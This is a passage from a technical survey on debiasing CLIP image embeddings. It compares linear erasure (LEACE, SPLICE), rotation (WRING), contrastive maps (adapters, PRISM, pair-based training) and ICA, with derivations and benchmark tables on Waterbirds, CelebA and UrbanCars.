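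Averaging the embeddings of many related descriptions can give a cleaner vector. For "land", Adila and colleagues asked a language model for related concepts and averaged their embeddings. When they removed only the land and water directions, single-word vectors raised worst-group accuracy from 29.6% to 31.5%. Averaged vectors raised it to 55.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 86.6% to 78.8%.

Their theory suggests why averaging could help. Suppose a cue vector has weight 1 on the cue and random errors with standard deviation σ on k − 1 other concepts. Deletion then leaves on average at most this share of the cue:

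$$\frac{(k-1)\sigma^2}{1+(k-1)\sigma^2}$$

With 501 concepts and σ = 0.02, up to a sixth of the cue remains, even though each error is tiny. Averaging descriptions reduces σ if their errors are independent, but it can't remove an error they all share, such as a link between pasture and cows.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives a linear map that prevents linear classifiers from learning the cue and changes the embeddings as little as possible on average. Once fitted on images labeled for the cue, the map can be applied to new images without labels.

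To stop a linear classifier from predicting a cue with two values, such as photo and sketch, the map must give both groups the same average embedding. This is enough for any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. By Jensen's inequality, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. Groups with the same average embedding also have the same average score under a linear classifier, so replacing every score with that average never increases the loss. The best linear classifier therefore does no better than one that ignores the image.

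Let g be the difference between the two group averages. An orthogonal projection that deletes g already meets the condition. LEACE also deletes g, but it measures how much of g to subtract from each image using the covariance matrix Σ:

$$x'=x-g\,\frac{g^\top\Sigma^{+}(x-\mu)}{g^\top\Sigma^{+}g}$$

Here μ is the overall average and Σ⁺ is the inverse of Σ, restricted to directions in which the data vary. The formula is equivalent to whitening the embeddings, deleting one direction and undoing the whitening.

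This guarantee can be the wrong goal when the cue is correlated with class. Suppose that, in the earlier example of four animals, 95% of dogs are shown in photos and 95% of cats in sketches. The average photo then differs from the average sketch by 1.2 along the style axis and, because most photos show dogs, by 0.72 along the class axis. When LEACE erases the difference between photos and sketches, it sets the style coordinate to zero and changes the class coordinate as follows.

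| Image | Share of all images | Class coordinate before | Class coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 47.5% | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Dog sketch | 2.5% | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Cat photo | 2.5% | −0.40 | −0.76 |
| Cat sketch | 47.5% | −0.40 | −0.04 |

Photos and sketches now have the same average, zero. But dog photos and cat sketches have almost merged, as they did when PCA deleted the first component. Deleting only the style axis would have kept dogs and cats apart, but it wouldn't have satisfied the guarantee, because a classifier could still have guessed "photo" from the animal being a dog.

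The guarantee also covers only convex losses, which don't include accuracy. In the table, a cutoff at zero still separates photos from sketches with 95% accuracy. A search that ranked the images by this coordinate would place a random photo above a random sketch 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about rankings, and contrasts global erasure with a version that applies the condition separately within each class.

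That version suits this problem better. Within each class, dogs or cats, the average photo and the average sketch differ only in style. Removing that difference leaves every dog at 0.40 and every cat at −0.40. The class-specific text pairs of Chuang and colleagues follow the same principle. With images, the method requires enough examples of the rare combinations to estimate their averages, though estimating an average takes far fewer images than estimating a full covariance matrix.

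Experiments with other encoders support balancing the groups. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) trained a linear map to split Waterbirds embeddings into parts for the bird, the background and everything else. They repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were the same size. For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a classifier that used only the bird part reached 78.7% accuracy in the worst group, versus 60.2% for one that used the whole embedding. Keeping only the top 20 principal components of the bird part raised this to 81.7%. Classifiers trained on images with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%, so a linear map could recover most of the possible improvement.

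### Finding the direction with a probe

Another approach is to train a linear probe to recognise the cue and then remove the direction of its weights from the embeddings. Iterative nullspace projection repeats this until no new probe can predict the cue.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, warn that a probe also uses features that are merely correlated with the cue. They found non-zero weights on such features even in a setup designed to favour learning the cue alone. In a collection where 95% of photos show dogs, detecting dogs helps a probe identify photos, especially when an image's style is unclear. Repeating the procedure makes this worse because class is the best remaining evidence of style once the style features are gone.

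A probe can be highly accurate without having found the cue's own direction. Even if accuracy is low after deletion, the deletion may have removed other information along with the cue.

### Keeping what predicts the class

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a method meant to erase a cue without damaging class information. Like LEACE, it makes the embeddings' covariance with the cue zero, but it also keeps their covariance with the class unchanged. Later papers, including *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), call the method SPLINCE.

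In one test, Holstege and colleagues removed gender from embeddings of short biographies while trying to preserve information about whether the person was a professor. When the two labels agreed 90% of the time, LEACE retained 7% of the squared length of the covariance between the embeddings and profession. Orthogonal projection retained 0.1%, and SPLICE retained all of it by design.

However, restoring the covariance doesn't restore lost information. Holstege and colleagues prove that all three methods lead to the same predictions after retraining a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because the methods delete the same direction and an invertible linear map can convert the output of any one into that of another.

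In the four-animal example, the images lie on a line after any of the three methods, with the dog sketch 19 times as far from zero as the dog photo. SPLICE stretches this line until the covariance with class returns to its original value, which makes the dog sketch's embedding about nine times as long as it was. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method can distort embeddings because it preserves the covariance even when that requires larger changes.

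The repair can make a difference when the classifier stays fixed, as CLIP's class prompts do. In the language model Llama 2 7B, Holstege and colleagues tried to erase gender stereotypes about professions while keeping facts about gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". Originally, a one-unit change in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor was 5.9 after orthogonal projection, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE, so SPLICE strengthened the factual signal well beyond its original level. Their image test used the raw pixels of CelebA photographs, so the effect on CLIP's zero-shot labels remains unknown.

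### Why other preferences grow

According to *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026), removing even a perfectly chosen cue direction also enlarges the other components of the embedding, because removal shortens the vector and rescaling then stretches what is left.

Let d₁ and d₂ be unit vectors for two groups that have nothing to do with the deleted cue, such as two breeds of dog. The preference of an embedding v for the first over the second is the difference between its cosine similarities:

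$$b=\frac{v\cdot d_1-v\cdot d_2}{|v|}$$

After deletion, the numerator loses the contribution of Pv and the denominator becomes |v − Pv|. Separating the two changes gives

$$b'=\frac{|v|}{|v-Pv|}\,b-\frac{Pv\cdot(d_1-d_2)}{|v-Pv|}$$

If the breed vectors are perpendicular to the cue subspace, the second term is zero and the preference is multiplied by |v|/|v − Pv|. Suppose v has length 1 and the deleted part, Pv, has length 0.6. By Pythagoras, the remainder, v − Pv, has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. The factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so a preference of 0.10 becomes 0.125.

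If the directions overlap, the result depends on how much the deleted part contributed to the preference. If it contributed 0.03 of the 0.10, the new preference is (0.10 − 0.03)/0.8, or 0.0875, which is smaller than before. If it contributed −0.03, the preference rises to 0.1625. The preference stays at 0.10 only if the contribution was exactly 0.02.

Ordinary prompts can produce large factors. Chuang and colleagues' landbird prompt had a similarity of 0.75 to a description of land, so deleting the direction of that description would leave at most 0.66 of the prompt embedding's length, which gives a factor of about 1.5.

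### Can this change a ranking?

A projected search query's similarities to all gallery images have the same denominator, so this common factor can't change the ranking on its own. The order depends only on (v − Pv)·d, where d is the image's embedding.

The factor matters if a system accepts every match above a fixed threshold. It also matters if one projects the gallery, because different images then have different factors. Suppose two images have similarities of 0.24 and 0.27 to a query that is perpendicular to the cue. If the deleted parts of the images have lengths 0.6 and 0.2, their new similarities are 0.300 and 0.276, which reverses their order.

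Deleting a cue from the query can make another cue more important in the ranking. Suppose an indoor background adds 0.06 to an image's score and an outdoor one subtracts 0.06, while being a labrador adds 0.04 and being a pit bull subtracts 0.04. An indoor pit bull scores 0.02 and an outdoor labrador −0.02. Without the background contributions, they score −0.04 and 0.04, and every labrador ranks above every pit bull. This happens with or without rescaling, because background no longer affects the scores.

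### Rotating instead of deleting

Gerych and colleagues propose an alternative called WRING, for Weighted Rotational Debiasing. It replaces the deleted part with a vector of the same length that favours none of the groups:

$$v'=v-Pv+|Pv|\,w,\qquad w=\frac{\tilde w}{|\tilde w|},\qquad \tilde w=A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

The bold 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying w̃ by Aᵀ gives that column, so w̃ has the same inner product with every cue vector.

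If indoors is (1, 0, 0) and outdoors is (0, 1, 0), projecting both out of the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives (0, 0, 0.8) before rescaling. WRING instead gives (0.42, 0.42, 0.8), which still has length one and is equally similar to both places. If two breed vectors are perpendicular to these axes, WRING leaves a 0.10 difference in the embedding's similarity to them unchanged. If the breed vectors overlap with the cue subspace, the difference changes by |Pv| w·(d₁ − d₂) − Pv·(d₁ − d₂), where v is the original embedding, P projects onto the cue subspace, w is the unit vector in that subspace equally similar to both places, and d₁ and d₂ are the breed vectors.

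WRING needs linearly independent cue vectors. It can't work with two exactly opposite vectors, because the only vector on their line that is equally similar to both is zero.

Deleting only the difference between the two places, (1, −1, 0), would also make them equal. The example would become (0.3, 0.3, 0.8), and rescaling would multiply other preferences by just 1.10. WRING then only has to lengthen the shared component from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.42, 0.42). Gerych and colleagues' projection baseline deletes both what distinguishes the groups and what they share, and much of its amplification therefore comes from deleting the shared part.

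### How well does rotation do?

Gerych and colleagues tested both methods in searches for pictures of people and dogs, with queries such as "ambitious" and descriptions of friendly dogs. They measured bias as the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the dataset. They debiased one cue and also checked one they had not targeted. The cue vectors in this table are averages of images.

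| CLIP encoder | Target bias, original | Target bias, projection | Target bias, WRING | Change in other bias, projection | Change in other bias, WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.048 | +26.7% | +0.4% |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.045 | +20.8% | −1.5% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.044 | +5.3% | +1.6% |

The two methods reduce the target bias about equally, but projection increases the other bias more. That increase varies widely, with reported spreads of 16 to 21 percentage points, so the 5.3% increase for the LAION model is hard to distinguish from no change.

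The growth factor can't explain this difference, because these tests ranked images for one query at a time. WRING adds |Pv| w·d to an image's score, so the two methods rank images differently only if the images vary in their similarity to w. When the cue vectors are average images, w probably reflects what most images in the collection have in common. Projection removes that part of the query, while WRING keeps some of it.

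Vectors from text worked much worse. Projection with text vectors left the target bias at 0.150 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and increased it to 0.161 and 0.162 for the other two encoders. WRING did about as badly with text vectors.

Gerych and colleagues used the dog pictures to test directly whether background bias can be removed from OpenAI's ViT-L/14. For queries about friendly dogs, projection reduced the background bias from 0.200 to 0.052, and WRING reduced it to 0.060. WRING changed the mix of breeds in the results about half as much as projection did.

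Projection can also disrupt the task the embeddings are used for. In a collection of fashion photographs, projecting the gender direction out of ViT-B/32 embeddings raised retrieval accuracy for tops from 44% to 86% but lowered it for bottoms from 26% to 11%. With WRING, accuracy was 52% for tops and 25% for bottoms.

For classification, Gerych and colleagues removed gender from the CelebA hair-colour task and measured worst-group accuracy for gender and three other attributes. They included FairerCLIP, which requires labels and training.

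| Attribute | Original | Projection | WRING | FairerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (the target) | 72.78% | 78.89% | 80.56% | 84.78% |
| Age | 87.42% | 85.14% | 85.59% | 82.66% |
| Skin tone | 86.36% | 85.30% | 85.00% | 83.33% |
| Nose shape | 85.88% | 84.55% | 85.22% | 84.21% |

WRING gained 7.8 points on gender and lost between 0.7 and 1.8 on the other attributes. Projection gained 6.1 and lost between 1.1 and 2.3. FairerCLIP gained the most on gender but lost the most on the other attributes. On skin tone, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew more with WRING (from 5.3 to 8.9 points) than with projection (to 6.4).

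WRING's lead over projection on gender is also very small. The smallest group in the CelebA test set, blond men, has 180 images, and the original, projection and WRING figures correspond exactly to 131, 142 and 145 correct images. If the figures are for this group, WRING's lead is three images.

Before projection, Chuang and colleagues' ViT-L/14 had the same 72.8% accuracy on CelebA as Gerych and colleagues' model, which suggests that the two teams used the same encoder. Projection lowered accuracy to 71.1% in Chuang and colleagues' test but raised it to 78.9% in Gerych and colleagues' test. If the setups were otherwise alike, changing the cue vectors shifted accuracy by nearly eight points, while switching between deleting and rotating shifted it by less than two.

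## What does contrastive debiasing learn, and when does it fail?

Deleting a cue direction works only as well as the vector describes the cue. Contrastive debiasing instead uses pairs of examples to train a map on the frozen embeddings. The map moves embeddings that should be similar closer together, such as those of a dog photo and a dog sketch, and moves embeddings that should differ further apart, such as those of a dog photo and a cat photo.

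If the map is a matrix W, the new embedding is z = Wx/|Wx|. With s for the cosine similarity after mapping, a simple loss for the three animals is

L = s(dog photo, cat photo) − s(dog photo, dog sketch)

Suppose W multiplies the class axis by a, the style axis by b and the shared axis by c. The loss is then

$$L=\frac{2\,(0.36\,b^2-0.16\,a^2)}{0.16\,a^2+0.36\,b^2+0.48\,c^2}$$

It starts at 0.40, when a, b and c are all 1, and reaches its minimum of −2 when b and c are zero. At that minimum, the map has deleted both the shared axis and the style axis. The two dogs have a similarity of 1, and the dog and cat photos have a similarity of −1, compared with 0.50 when only style was projected out.

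Pulling the two dogs together is not enough alone, because they become identical whenever b is zero, even if a is also zero and every animal has the same embedding.

### Training on labelled images

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, applied this idea to CLIP with an adapter, a small two-layer network that transforms the frozen embeddings. They had class labels for the training images but no labels for the cue, so they used CLIP's own mistakes to choose the examples:

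1. Take an image u that the class prompts misclassify, such as a waterbird on land.
2. Choose P images of the same class that the prompts classify correctly. These are the positives, and many will show waterbirds on water.
3. Choose the images of other classes that lie closest to u. These are the negatives, and many will show landbirds on land.

The loss for u is

$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{s(u,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(u,p)/\tau}+\sum_{m}e^{s(u,m)/\tau}}$$

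where p runs over the positives and m over the negatives. It falls when u moves towards its positives or away from its negatives. A second loss keeps every image close to the prompt for its class.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Class prompts | 25.7% | 62.1% |
| Linear classifier | 65.9% | 28.3% |
| Adapter without the contrastive loss | 78.4% | 36.7% |
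| Contrastive adapter | 86.9% | 84.6% |

On CelebA, training an ordinary adapter on class labels alone gave much lower worst-group accuracy than classifying with prompts, and the contrastive loss reversed this. The contrastive loss lost its advantage on an animal dataset whose groups were subclasses of nearly equal size. With ResNet-50 embeddings, the contrastive adapter's worst-group accuracy there was 62.0%, compared with 70.7% for the ordinary adapter.

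Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, pursue the same goal without pairs. They measure how strongly an embedding depends on a label by summing squared covariances, using kernel functions that also capture nonlinear relationships. They then train maps for image and text embeddings that increase dependence on the class, reduce dependence on the cue and keep the two aligned. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% on Waterbirds and 85.2% on CelebA. When CLIP's own predictions replaced the class labels, the figures were 78.1% and 86.1%. Like LEACE, the objective can also remove class information when class and cue are correlated.

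### Training on sentences

In *CLAP*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network only on text, because style is easier to change in a sentence than in a photograph. They generated prompts such as "a realistic painting of a large red car" and made altered copies by deleting the size, colour, image type or art style, or by changing the word order. They trained the network to match each prompt with its altered copy, and each class name with the altered prompts for that class. They then applied the network to image embeddings.

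Zero-shot accuracy with the prompt "a photo of a" plus the class name rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on PACS and from 57.7% to 59.0% on DomainNet. A version trained on cropped and recoloured synthetic images lowered accuracy on DomainNet to 51.6%. A linear classifier trained on one image per class gained about 10 points on PACS and 1.5 on DomainNet. These gains are better evidence of improved class structure than the zero-shot gains, because the linear classifier learns from images rather than prompts.

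The loss does not remove style completely, though. Two prompts for the same class count as a mismatch if they appear in the same batch, so the network can lower the loss by keeping some of the details that distinguish them.

### PRISM

PRISM, the method of Molahasani and colleagues, also trains on sentences, but chooses them to separate class from cue. It works as follows:

1. Give a language model the class prompts and ask which misleading attributes might go with each class.
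2. Ask it for scene descriptions with gaps for the class and the attribute, and fill the gaps with every combination. For Waterbirds, this produces both kinds of bird in both kinds of place.
3. Embed the descriptions with CLIP's text encoder.
4. Train a linear map so that descriptions of the same class in different places become similar, and descriptions of different classes in the same place become dissimilar.
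5. Apply the map to image embeddings and class prompts, then classify as usual.

Apart from a constant factor, the loss in step 4 is

$$\sum_{\substack{\text{same class}\\ \text{different cue}}}(1-s)\;+\sum_{\substack{\text{different class}\\ \text{same cue}}}\max(0,\;s-m)$$

where s is the similarity of two mapped descriptions and m is a margin. With m = 0.6, the best value on both test datasets, a landbird and a waterbird in the same forest add 0.2 to the loss if their similarity is 0.8, and nothing once it is 0.6 or less. The calibration step of Chuang and colleagues also brought together descriptions that differed only in the cue. PRISM adds the term that keeps the classes apart. Molahasani and colleagues call the map a projection, but nothing in the loss makes it an orthogonal one.

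A simpler version, PRISM-mini, skips the training. It prompts the language model for only the attributes, embeds them, and removes the subspace they span, as in the previous section.

| Encoder and method | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 89.3% | 36.4% | 87.6% | 72.8% |
| ViT-L/14, PRISM-mini | 92.6% | 69.5% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
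| ViT-L/14, PRISM | 93.6% | 84.2% | 86.9% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 92.8% | 38.3% | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, PRISM-mini | 91.7% | 62.0% | 79.2% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50, PRISM | 91.9% | 70.2% | 89.0% | 83.3% |

PRISM beat PRISM-mini in every comparison, by 1.4 to 14.7 points of worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, PRISM-mini lowered the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy. But PRISM's results depend heavily on the language model. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 84.0% with GPT-4o, 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with Llama 3.2. The last two are below the 72.8% of CLIP without debiasing.

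To check their premise that texts and images share biases, Molahasani and colleagues used the class prompts to classify written descriptions of birds in various places. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.1% for descriptions and 38.3% for images, which they take as confirmation. Accuracy in the other groups was less similar. For descriptions, it was at least 96.8% in both groups with the usual background and at most 41.9% in both groups with the unusual one. For images, it was only 59.8% in one group with the usual background but 87.6% in one with the unusual background. A map fitted to the descriptions may therefore correct a different background effect from the one in the images.

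### Two shortcuts at once

Mertia and colleagues tested several of these methods on UrbanCars, using ViT-L/14. They classified the debiased embeddings both with class prompts and with a newly trained linear classifier. In the table, "worst group" is the lower of the accuracies on the two groups in which both the scene and the object contradict the class.

| Method | Prompts, overall | Prompts, worst group | Linear classifier, overall | Linear classifier, worst group |
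|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 50.0% | 0.0% | 83.9% | 38.7% |
| RoboShot | 51.8% | 0.0% | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| PRISM-mini | 53.6% | 6.5% | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini, told the true shortcuts | 55.7% | 9.7% | 76.6% | 21.0% |
| PRISM | 53.4% | 1.6% | 61.5% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, told the true shortcuts | 59.5% | 30.7% | 67.9% | 17.7% |
| FairerCLIP | 81.3% | 58.1% | 50.8% | 8.1% |

(The main comparison gives 81.2% for the linear classifier's overall accuracy without debiasing, but the supplement's 83.9% matches the gap to the worst group that the paper reports.)

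With a linear classifier, every method in the table did worse than no debiasing. Each of these groups has only 62 test images, so 38.7% is 24 correct images and 3.2% is two. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 17.7% and 21.0% is only two images.

When classifying with prompts, the methods matched or beat the baseline, which was zero. FairerCLIP, at 58.1%, and SEM, at 61.3%, also beat the linear classifier without debiasing. SEM uses sparse codes to edit only the class prompts. Whether debiasing hurts performance on UrbanCars therefore depends on the classifier used afterward.

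PRISM falls short partly because it relies on a language model to predict the shortcuts from the class names. The names can suggest that trucks appear on country roads, but not that someone pasted a fire hydrant beside the car. Ordinary web images contain equally unexpected cues. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test images raised ViT-L/14's zero-shot accuracy on cartons by 12 points but lowered its accuracy over all classes by 4.4 points.

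Wrong guesses can't be the whole explanation, because PRISM still scored only 17.7% with descriptions that named the true shortcuts. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the cause is overlap between the two shortcut directions. Because their cosine similarity is 0.58, deleting one leaves √(1 − 0.58²), or 81%, of the other's length, which the classifier can still use. They identify this with what Li and colleagues named the "whac-a-mole" effect, in which suppressing one shortcut makes a model rely more on another.

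### Is it whac-a-mole?

Li and colleagues found the effect by training ResNet-50 networks on UrbanCars. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both cues contradicted the class. Group DRO, a training method from Sagawa and colleagues, focuses training on the group with the highest loss, so it requires cue labels.

| Training | Scene contradicts | Object contradicts | Both contradict |
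|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, scene labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one cue more than doubled the drop caused by the other. But accuracy improved when both cues contradicted the class.

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains this pattern with a simple linear model, in which class and cues each add to or subtract from a score. A cue that matches the class 95% of the time has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Suppose the class evidence has a weight of 2. A car with the usual scene but the wrong object scores 2 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2, which is correct. Removing the scene cue lowers the score to −0.94, which is wrong, because the scene no longer cancels the effect of the object. A car with both cues wrong goes from −3.89 to −0.94, so it is misclassified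 either way. In this model, removing one shortcut can lower a particular group's accuracy but never the worst-group accuracy.

PRISM's results on UrbanCars look different, because accuracy fell whether the scene or the object contradicted the class. With the linear classifier, worst-group accuracy fell from 68.6% to 32.3% when the scene contradicted the class, counting cars with either kind of object, and from 65.3% to 33.1% when the object did, counting cars in either kind of scene. It fell from 38.7% to 3.2% when both did. If PRISM had exchanged one shortcut for another, at least one of the first two figures would have risen.

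The overlap of 0.58 doesn't explain the result for PRISM-mini either. When given the true shortcuts, PRISM-mini deletes the whole subspace spanned by its descriptions of both, which removes both text directions however much they overlap. Some of the cue may remain in the image embeddings outside that subspace, but a loss of class information, which Mertia and colleagues also propose, better explains why overall accuracy fell too. A classifier with weaker evidence of class will depend more on any remaining cues.

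### Learning from the closest pairs

Mertia and colleagues therefore avoid descriptions altogether. Their own method uses the fact that the most similar cross-class pairs in UrbanCars nearly always share a cue:

1. Select every cross-class pair whose similarity exceeds a cutoff. On UrbanCars, these are the 986 pairs examined earlier.
2. For each image, pick a random image of the same class whose similarity to it is below another cutoff. Keep about as many of these pairs as there are cross-class pairs.
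3. Start with W as the identity matrix, which leaves the embeddings unchanged.
4. Train W to lower the similarity of the selected cross-class pairs and raise that of the same-class pairs.
5. Classify the mapped images with a new linear classifier or with the original prompts.

The two losses, averaged over their pairs, are

$$L_{\text{push}}=\operatorname{mean}\,\max(0,\;s-m_{\text{push}}),\qquad L_{\text{pull}}=\operatorname{mean}\,\max(0,\;m_{\text{pull}}-s)$$

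These are hinge losses. Like the second term of PRISM's loss, each stops acting on a pair once it reaches the margin.

Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, averaged over three runs, was 81.2% with both the linear classifier and the prompt-based one. Overall accuracy was 90.6% with the linear classifier and 89.8% with prompts. On the training images, the chance that a random same-class pair was more similar than a random cross-class pair rose from 75.4% to 98.0%.

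On Waterbirds, the map raised worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 80.0% with a linear classifier and from 39.6% to 82.0% with prompts. In the same test, PRISM scored 64.8% and 67.9%, well below the 84.2% that Molahasani and colleagues report for it. Mertia and colleagues left the contrastive adapter out of their comparison, although it also pushes an image away from its nearest neighbours in other classes. The adapter reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, higher than either of the map's results, but in a different setup.

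The table shows a linear classifier's accuracy on UrbanCars when parts of the loss are removed one at a time to find out which ones matter. The results appear to come from single runs.

| Loss | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Push and pull, with margins | 90.9% | 83.9% |
| Push and pull, without margins | 90.7% | 79.0% |
| Push only, with margins | 85.5% | 48.4% |
| Push only, without margins | 87.1% | 58.1% |
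| Pull only, with margins | 71.8% | 6.5% |
| Pull only, without margins | 87.7% | 61.3% |

Using both losses clearly works best. The benefit of the margins is less certain, since the 4.8-point difference comes from three images. The pulling loss alone, with a margin, did worse than no debiasing, as the dog example suggests it might. But without a margin the same loss reached 61.3%, which the example doesn't explain.

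### Where the gain comes from

The map adds no information to the embeddings. If W has an inverse, a linear classifier with weights w on the mapped embeddings gives the score

w·(Wx) = (Wᵀw)·x

which is also the score of a linear classifier on the original embeddings. Rescaling to length one changes the size of the score but not its sign, so apart from the effect of a constant offset, the same decision boundary was available before. Training simply didn't find it. W stretches the directions that separate the selected pairs, and a classifier with a penalty on large weights will then prefer those directions.

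Results for other encoders fit this account. These are worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars from single runs with a linear classifier.

| Encoder | Without the map | With the map | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 38.7% | 83.9% | 45.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 62.9% | 87.1% | 24.2 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 80.7% | 83.9% | 3.2 |

After mapping, the three encoders' results differ by at most two images. CLIP's embeddings apparently held about as much usable information about these cars as DINOv3's, but an ordinary linear classifier used CLIP's much less effectively. Mapping improved DINOv3's result by only two images.

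Accuracy with prompts is less dependable. The map changes the image embeddings but not the prompts, and the loss doesn't involve text, so rotating all the mapped embeddings together would leave the loss unchanged but spoil their match with the prompts. Only starting the map at the identity matrix keeps the two aligned. In a separate single run on UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy with prompts was 66.1%, well below the three-run average of 81.2%, while the linear classifier still reached 83.9%.

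### Counterexamples, similar classes and tuning

The pair-based method needs a class label for every training image (8,000 on UrbanCars), but nobody has to name the cue. PRISM needs only the class names. The fairest baseline for the pair-based method is therefore the linear classifier without debiasing, which uses the same labels.

The training set must also contain counterexamples, meaning images whose cue contradicts their class. If every dog is a photo and every cat is a sketch, no cross-class pair shares a style, so pushing the closest pairs apart can't identify style as a nuisance and would instead amplify it. With the coordinates from the three-animal example, the first training step would stretch the style axis 2.25 times as fast as the class axis, because style contributes more to the difference between a dog photo and a cat sketch.

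A few counterexamples seem to be enough for the map to help. In BFFHQ, a set of faces classified by age with a demographic shortcut, the map raised worst-group accuracy from 78.0% to 84.0% when 0.5% of the training images were counterexamples, and from 92.0% to 95.9% when 5% were. Most of the rise from 84.0% to 95.9% comes from better training data, since the linear classifier without the map improved by 14.0 points over the same range, compared with 11.9 points with it. Mertia and colleagues present that rise as a strength of selecting pairs from the data.

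Images of different classes can also be close because the classes are alike. A jaguar and a cheetah share a spotted coat, and pushing them apart may help a classifier, but it doesn't remove a shortcut. A dog mislabelled as a cat would probably be among the "cats" closest to other dogs, and the method would push it away from them. UrbanCars, Waterbirds and BFFHQ each have two classes, and BAR, the test with the most classes, has six human actions, each with a typical setting. On BAR, the map's lead over PRISM with a linear classifier was 1.4 points in the worst group, apparently one image out of 71. It is unknown how the method would behave with hundreds of similar classes.

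Calling a method free of cue labels can also be misleading if such labels were used to tune it. Zhang and Ré state that they chose their settings using group labels for the validation images, as do Dehdashtian and colleagues. Mertia and colleagues chose cutoffs and margins for each dataset on a validation set, but don't state whether they judged them by overall or worst-group accuracy.

On UrbanCars, even overall validation accuracy would have helped Mertia and colleagues choose settings somewhat, because the validation images show each cue with its usual class only half the time, so settings that reduce reliance on the cues score higher. For someone who has only a skewed collection, a classifier that relies on the cues can score highest on validation images with the same skew. Many neighbouring settings came within a few points of the chosen ones on UrbanCars, so the method may tolerate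 imperfect tuning, but Mertia and colleagues report no test in which the validation set was as skewed as the training set.

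## Can independent components or sparse codes isolate style and background?

Contrastive debiasing uses class labels or written descriptions to find the directions to suppress. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead searches the embeddings, without labels or descriptions, for directions along which the images vary independently. If class and style vary independently in a collection, ICA might give each its own axis, and someone could then delete the style axis.

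### How ICA works

ICA assumes that each embedding, after subtracting the average, is a linear mixture of hidden sources:

$$x=As$$

The entries of s are the sources, such as class and style, and the matrix A mixes them. Both are unknown. The method also assumes that the sources are statistically independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian, meaning that its values follow a bell curve. It has two steps:

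1. Whiten the embeddings, so that the variance is 1 in every direction.
2. Rotate the whitened embeddings until their values along each axis look as little like a bell curve as possible.

If each source has variance 1, the covariance matrix is C = AAᵀ, and the whitened embedding is z = C^(−1/2)x = Qs for some orthogonal matrix Q. Whitening therefore undoes the mixing except for a rotation (and possibly a reflection). The second step is to look for that rotation. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so the least bell-shaped axes are probably the unmixed sources. The widely used FastICA algorithm searches for these axes.

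Excess kurtosis is one measure of how far a source's distribution is from a Gaussian. For a source s with mean 0 and variance 1, it equals E[s⁴] − 3, which is zero if s is Gaussian. In the four-animal example, the whitened images lie at (±1, ±1), so PCA can no longer distinguish between axes. But the excess kurtosis is −2 along the class and style axes and only −1 along the diagonals, so ICA picks out the class and style axes.

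Unlike PCA, ICA doesn't need the two sources to have different variances. However, it returns the axes in no particular order and with arbitrary signs, so someone still has to work out which axis encodes style.

ICA can also fail when style is correlated with class. Suppose again that 95% of dogs are in photos and 95% of cats are in sketches. The rotation with the largest total kurtosis, ignoring signs, then gives these coordinates:

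| Image | Share of all images | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 47.5% | 1.03 | 0 |
| Cat sketch | 47.5% | −1.03 | 0 |
| Dog sketch | 2.5% | 0 | 4.47 |
| Cat photo | 2.5% | 0 | −4.47 |

The first axis separates dog photos from cat sketches, the two common kinds of image, and the second separates dog sketches from cat photos, the two rare kinds. Neither axis isolates style, and deleting either one makes the two kinds it separates identical. The rare images have an excess kurtosis of 17 along their axis, so they strongly influence the rotation.

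### A theorem about CLIP's training

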